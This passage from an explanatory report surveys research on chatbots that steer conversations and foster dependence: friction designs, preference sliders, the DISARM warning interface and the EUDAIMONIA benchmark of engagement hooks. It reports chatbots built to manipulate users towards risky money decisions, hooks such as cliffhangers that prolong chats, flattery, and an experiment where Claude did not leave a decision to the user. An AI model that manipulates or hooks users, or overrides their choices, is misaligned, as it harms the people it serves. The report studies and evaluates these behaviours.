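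Random assignment would put about as many lonely people in each group, and about as many people who were already dependent, so neither loneliness nor earlier dependence would be likely to explain a difference between the groups. If the group whose chatbot led conversations still became more dependent, the leading would be the likely cause.

But instructions don't guarantee who leads. Some people would ignore every offer from the version told to lead, and others would let the version told to follow make their decisions by asking it what to do. The researchers would need to check the transcripts for who controlled the turns and, harder to judge, whose plan the conversation served. They should still compare everyone by the version they received. Comparing only the people who followed the chatbot would bring back the original problem, since lonely or dependent people might be the most likely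 to follow.

Participants should also be free to talk for as long as they like, because longer conversations may be one way that leading creates dependence, and a fixed daily session would hide this. A third group could use the version that leads, but with a daily time limit, to show how much of any effect came from the extra time.

After about three months, all participants would go without chatbots for a week. The researchers could record how many people used one anyway, how distressed they were, whether they turned to friends, and how well they managed tasks such as writing a difficult email. This would cover practical dependence as well as the emotional dependence that most trials so far have concentrated on.

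Such a trial would have to be large, because dependence is probably uncommon. Suppose 5% of people became dependent on the following version and 8% on the leading one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)²

or about 1,055 people. Two groups would therefore need slightly more people than the British trial recruited, before allowing for anyone who dropped out. A smaller trial could detect changes in an average score, but the average might hardly move even if a few people were in serious trouble.

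Testing whether dependence makes people give up the lead would take a different experiment, because researchers can't ethically make people dependent at random. They could instead change people's alternatives to the chatbot, for example by offering half of a group of heavy users a place in a weekly club or regular calls with a volunteer. If power-dependence theory is right, those people should turn down more of the chatbot's proposals and find it easier to leave when they mean to, even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

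## What gives users more control?

Making a chatbot less convenient can keep people in charge of the work they do with it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six such obstacles, which designers call friction, on 24 people. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power: one without help, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each obstacle. After each paragraph, they rated how much the writing felt like their own, from 1 to 5. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00.

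| Version | What the chatbot did | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | +2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Required at least 20 words from the user and wrote about half as many back | +1.92 |
| Less is More | Gave one sentence at a time | +1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Hid its reply again after 15 seconds | +1.21 |
| User Echo | Made the user draft an answer before it replied | +1.04 |
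| Hold Reveal | Showed its reply only while the user held down four keys | +1.00 |
| No chatbot | | +2.71 |

People's sense of ownership over their writing may depend more on what a chatbot does with their answers than on whether it asks questions. Elenchus, the chatbot that took the most initiative, also left people with the strongest sense of ownership. It responded to requests for help with questions the user hadn't invited. But in Miura and colleagues' email experiment, people felt less like authors when the AI asked the questions. This is probably because the email AI turned short answers into a finished draft, while people using Elenchus had to write every sentence themselves.

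All six obstacles made the task slower and more demanding. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes. Every version with an obstacle took longer on average than writing alone. Writing alone also scored highest for ownership and for how much people could later remember of what they wrote. For a short paragraph that needs no research, someone who wants the writing to feel like their own would do better to write without the chatbot. Obstacles make more sense for tasks that people can't manage unaided, but the study did not include any.

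Some obstacles increased people's sense of ownership by discouraging them from using the chatbot. Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal made its replies hard to read or copy, and one participant said of the timer, "I just wrote it myself". This made people more independent of the chatbot but did not give them more control over it. Other participants got around the rules. One padded their prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

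An obstacle that helped one person could get in another's way. One participant already knew what they wanted to argue and needed supporting facts, but Elenchus kept asking questions. When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between questions and direct help. OpenAI already offers something like this in ChatGPT's study mode, which takes users through a problem step by step. An optional obstacle leaves users in charge, but they may turn it off when they are tired or in a hurry, which is when they are most likely to accept whatever the chatbot writes.

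### Sliders for the chatbot's answers

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, gave people a more direct control. In one version of their chatbot, users moved a slider from -100 to 100 to say, for example, whether they wanted cheap or luxurious suggestions. The "steering" in the title is something the user does to the chatbot. The slider doesn't add an instruction to the conversation. It changes the model's internal calculations while it writes:

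adjusted state = original state + *d* × *v*

Here *v* is a direction the researchers calculated by comparing the model's internal states for luxurious and cheap answers, and *d* is the slider's position. Kirk and colleagues used the same general technique to make their chatbot friendlier or colder.

Fourteen people tried four versions while looking for gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. The researchers compared the answers people received with the preferences they had stated beforehand.

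| How the chatbot learned the preference | Correlation between preference and answers |
|---|---|
| The user described it in messages | 0.11 |
| The user set a slider | 0.46 |
| The user chose between sample answers before starting | 0.59 |
| The chatbot inferred it from the user's messages | 0.26 |

The control itself probably contributed little to the highest figure. In the version with sample answers, the setting people ended up with barely correlated with what the chatbot then wrote (0.04). One person's choices led the chatbot to assume a strong preference for cheap gifts, so they had to keep asking for designer ones. People using this version seem to have got what they wanted mainly by typing requests. The result for the slider is more convincing because the slider's position correlated with the answers (0.54).

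None of the three new versions made people feel significantly more in control than the ordinary chatbot, though with 14 participants the study could have missed all but a large difference. Six people were most likely to reuse the slider, five the version that inferred their preferences, and three the one with sample answers. One participant who liked the slider felt "more in control of the kind of answers I wanted to see". Another participant preferred to "just dump my thoughts" and leave the rest to the chatbot. But some people wanted to see and correct what the chatbot had inferred, and one felt judged by the idea that it might get their preferences wrong.

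These controls change what an answer contains, but the user can still end up following the chatbot's lead. A slider for how often the chatbot asks questions or proposes a next step would give users more control over who leads. Bo and colleagues did not test such a slider. Their method requires access to the model's internal workings, so users of ChatGPT or Claude would have to wait for the company to add one.

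### Warnings during the conversation

A slider is little help to someone who doesn't know that the chatbot is working against them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window and the rest used DISARM.

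After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Users who clicked on it saw the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what aim it might serve. This resembles the transparency on demand that Yun and colleagues proposed, but adds one compulsory notice for people who wouldn't think to ask.

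People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. They were less willing to act on its advice too, though that difference was smaller.

The warnings worked even though many people hardly argued. DISARM's users simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along with the chatbot more often also changed their beliefs more, but this may be because people who are easier to persuade argue less.

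DISARM has a serious practical limitation, because it relied on the chatbot to disclose its own tactics. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and aim before each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to supply this information. When Smith and colleagues had another model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human labellers was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two human labellers agreed only moderately with each other, so the task may be poorly defined.

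Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so we can't tell whether DISARM would also make people reject good advice from an honest chatbot. An unreliable detector could make this happen often. The experiment also didn't test whether the opening notice would have been enough without the explanations. A warning and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookselling experiment. This suggests that the explanations may matter, but choosing a book is very different from asking for advice.

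Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't respond to the warning by leaving. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which makes people feel safe continuing to talk to a chatbot they would be better off leaving.

### Testing models for engagement hooks

If users and detectors both struggle to notice manipulation, outsiders can instead test models for bad behaviors. *EUDAIMONIA* tests for nine, including flattery, claims to have feelings and "engagement hooks". A hook is any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and reminders that the chatbot is always available.

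The researchers searched WildChat for casual opening messages where ChatGPT's reply had shown one of these habits, and kept 322. They added 647 messages that AI models had rewritten from other real ones to make the habits more likely. Three older models answered every message. If any showed a habit, the researchers added a check for that habit to the message, which gave 3,147 checks in all. To test a newer model, they send it each message with no system prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges which checks each reply fails. Since they chose messages that tend to bring out these habits, the failure rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

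Grok 4.7 had the lowest overall failure rate of the 26 models, at 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% of its checks. Grok 3 had the highest rate, at 67.3%. xAI released Grok 4.7 only 19 months after Grok 3, which suggests that a company can reduce these habits quickly. Greater general ability didn't guarantee a lower failure rate. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score higher than Grok 4.7 on a broad index of model intelligence, but they failed more often. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to think also made almost no difference.

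Grok 4.7 also did best on engagement hooks, and the worst model's failure rate was more than 50 percentage points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36.3% of its hook checks. These figures are less certain than the overall ones. In a sample of 20 replies, pairs of people agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply contained a hook. Claude's judgements matched theirs 82.5% of the time, while those of GPT-5.4, tested as an alternative judge, matched only 57.5%. Slightly rewording the user's message reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other habit. The overall ranking was much steadier and hardly changed when another company's model was the judge.

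The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply. They have kept these conversations private, so companies can't train their models on them. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best. But five turns is short compared with the conversations in which people have become most absorbed. The test also checks only for too much initiative, so a model might do well on hooks by never volunteering anything, even a question that would prevent a mistake.

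### Is chat itself the problem?

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that chat makes people feel more in control than they are. Users can type anything, ask for a new answer or change the subject. But the chatbot usually gives one answer and selects which facts and opinions to include. Users can't see what it left out, and they may not think to look because the answer sounds complete.

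The argument also applies when a chatbot ends its answer by asking which of several next steps the user wants. The user gets to choose, but only among the chatbot's options. Ghosh and colleagues think such questions also make the user less likely to challenge the answer, because people in a cooperative conversation answer the question they were just asked. For example, a user who gets advice about protein and is then offered a meal plan or a shopping list may focus on choosing between them and forget to ask whether the advice was right.

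One proposal is for companies to build more tools for particular tasks, with sliders, structured searches and simulations that let people see how changing the input changes the result. Chat could remain as an extra. Another proposal is for chatbots to offer several perspectives when a question has no single right answer.

This is an argument rather than an experiment. Its point about closing questions fits the behaviour of InVivoGPT's donors, who often followed ChatGPT's attempts to steer. Its comparison with search engines is weaker, because a search engine also decides what to put first, and a chatbot's user can ask for the opposing view in one sentence. Ghosh and colleagues reply that asking this way takes skill and may not change the answer much.

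A stronger reply is that other interfaces require knowledge that many people lack. One of the people Beacock and colleagues studied had to fix a door but didn't know what the broken part was called. He sent ChatGPT a photograph, which it was able to interpret. He would have needed the part's name to use a search box, and he could have used a specialised tool only if he had known it existed. Ghosh and colleagues partly agree. They say that chat has real benefits for language learners, people with certain disabilities and others who find ordinary interfaces difficult, but they object to its becoming the only option.

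Direct comparisons don't show that chat is worse to work with. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard, a screen of charts and figures, for decisions in industry. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding, were no less accurate with it overall, and were faster with it on simpler tasks. In an earlier study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), eight people had more confidence in the chatbot, eight in the dashboard and four in both. These results don't refute the main argument, because effort, accuracy and confidence are different from control. A chatbot that does the searching for someone will feel easier to use even if it narrows what they see.

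Many participants in Beacock and colleagues' study said that chatbots had made them more capable, but some feared losing abilities they already had. One man was glad of the help with data analysis, but told himself "You're getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

A possible compromise is to keep the conversation but include several AI personas. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, call for research on such interfaces, partly because they think a single voice narrows people's beliefs. Users might find it easier to disagree with one persona if another already has, but one company would still design them all.

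### What the companies' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how Claude should behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone might who asks for code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to people who turn to it, while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

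In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its equivalent, the Model Spec, about respecting people's ties to the rest of the world. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and a reader can check a transcript for such language. Anthropic's standard, whether someone would endorse their reliance on reflection, is much harder to judge, even for the person concerned. In Cheng and colleagues' study, most of the people who saw their own histories were surprised by them.

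Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, though it may voice concerns. Yang's experiment with a simulated executive suggests that Claude doesn't always leave the decision to the user. But the executive's change of mind also affected the employee he had removed, so it arguably wasn't purely his own business.

*EUDAIMONIA* offers some indirect evidence on whether models behave as these documents prescribe. It tests models against its researchers' own code, which overlaps considerably with the documents. GPT-6 Astra did better than any other model at not presenting itself as a replacement for human company. This is consistent with OpenAI's new section, though other changes in training could explain it. Claude Opus 4.6's failures on engagement hooks are harder to reconcile with the idea of a trusted friend. However, those tests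 used no system prompt, and Anthropic uses system prompts in its own apps to discourage some of these habits. Developers who build products on Claude write their own prompts, so their users may see more of the hooks.

### What the law requires

Companies can change their rules at any time, and users can't enforce them. Laws are more durable, but most laws on companion chatbots deal with what users are told. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's law on AI companions on 5 November 2025. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. The Chinese column describes the draft rules on human-like interactive AI that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025.

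| | California | New York | European Union, Article 5 | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and manipulation | No general rule | No general rule | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Bans using manipulation or emotional traps to draw people into unreasonable decisions |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Only if the general ban applies | Emotional companions must offer an easy exit and not obstruct it |
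| Dependence | No general rule | No general rule | Only if the general ban applies | Companies must not aim to cause addiction or replace social contact |
| Disclosure | The chatbot must say it is AI if a reasonable person could think it human | The chatbot must say it is not human at the start and at least every three hours | None in this article | Users must know they are dealing with AI |
| Breaks | A reminder at least every three hours, for users known to be minors | None | None in this article | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |

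Both American laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referring them to crisis services. An early version of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

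New York's law uses conversational initiative to help define which chatbots it covers, but doesn't limit it. Part of its definition of an AI companion is that the system asks unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Chatbots covered by the law can still ask as many of these questions as before, provided they also say that they aren't human.

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI addresses a real weakness. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the most common failure for both Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra was not saying that they were AIs when a user seemed to be treating them as a person. But people can know that a chatbot is an AI without knowing what it is trying to do. Everyone who talked to Day knew that it was an AI, yet half of them never felt that it had an agenda.

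These rules might have done little for Allan Brooks, even if they had been in force where he lived. California's reminders to take a break are for minors, and he was an adult. New York's reminders would have told him several times a day that he wasn't talking to a human, which he already knew, when he needed to hear that his discovery wasn't real.

Article 5 could apply more widely, because it covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The main obstacle is that the harm must be significant. If a chatbot delays someone's departure by a minute and a half by pressing them to stay, that would almost certainly not qualify, and it would be hard to prove that thousands of such delays had made a particular person dependent.

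The Chinese draft is the only one of the four that directly addresses users' attempts to end a conversation. Its rule against obstructing an exit would seem to prohibit a chatbot from describing itself grabbing the user's arm, but might not cover a cheerful promise of "one more thing". A regulator could at least check compliance cheaply by repeating De Freitas's test of how apps respond when users say goodbye.
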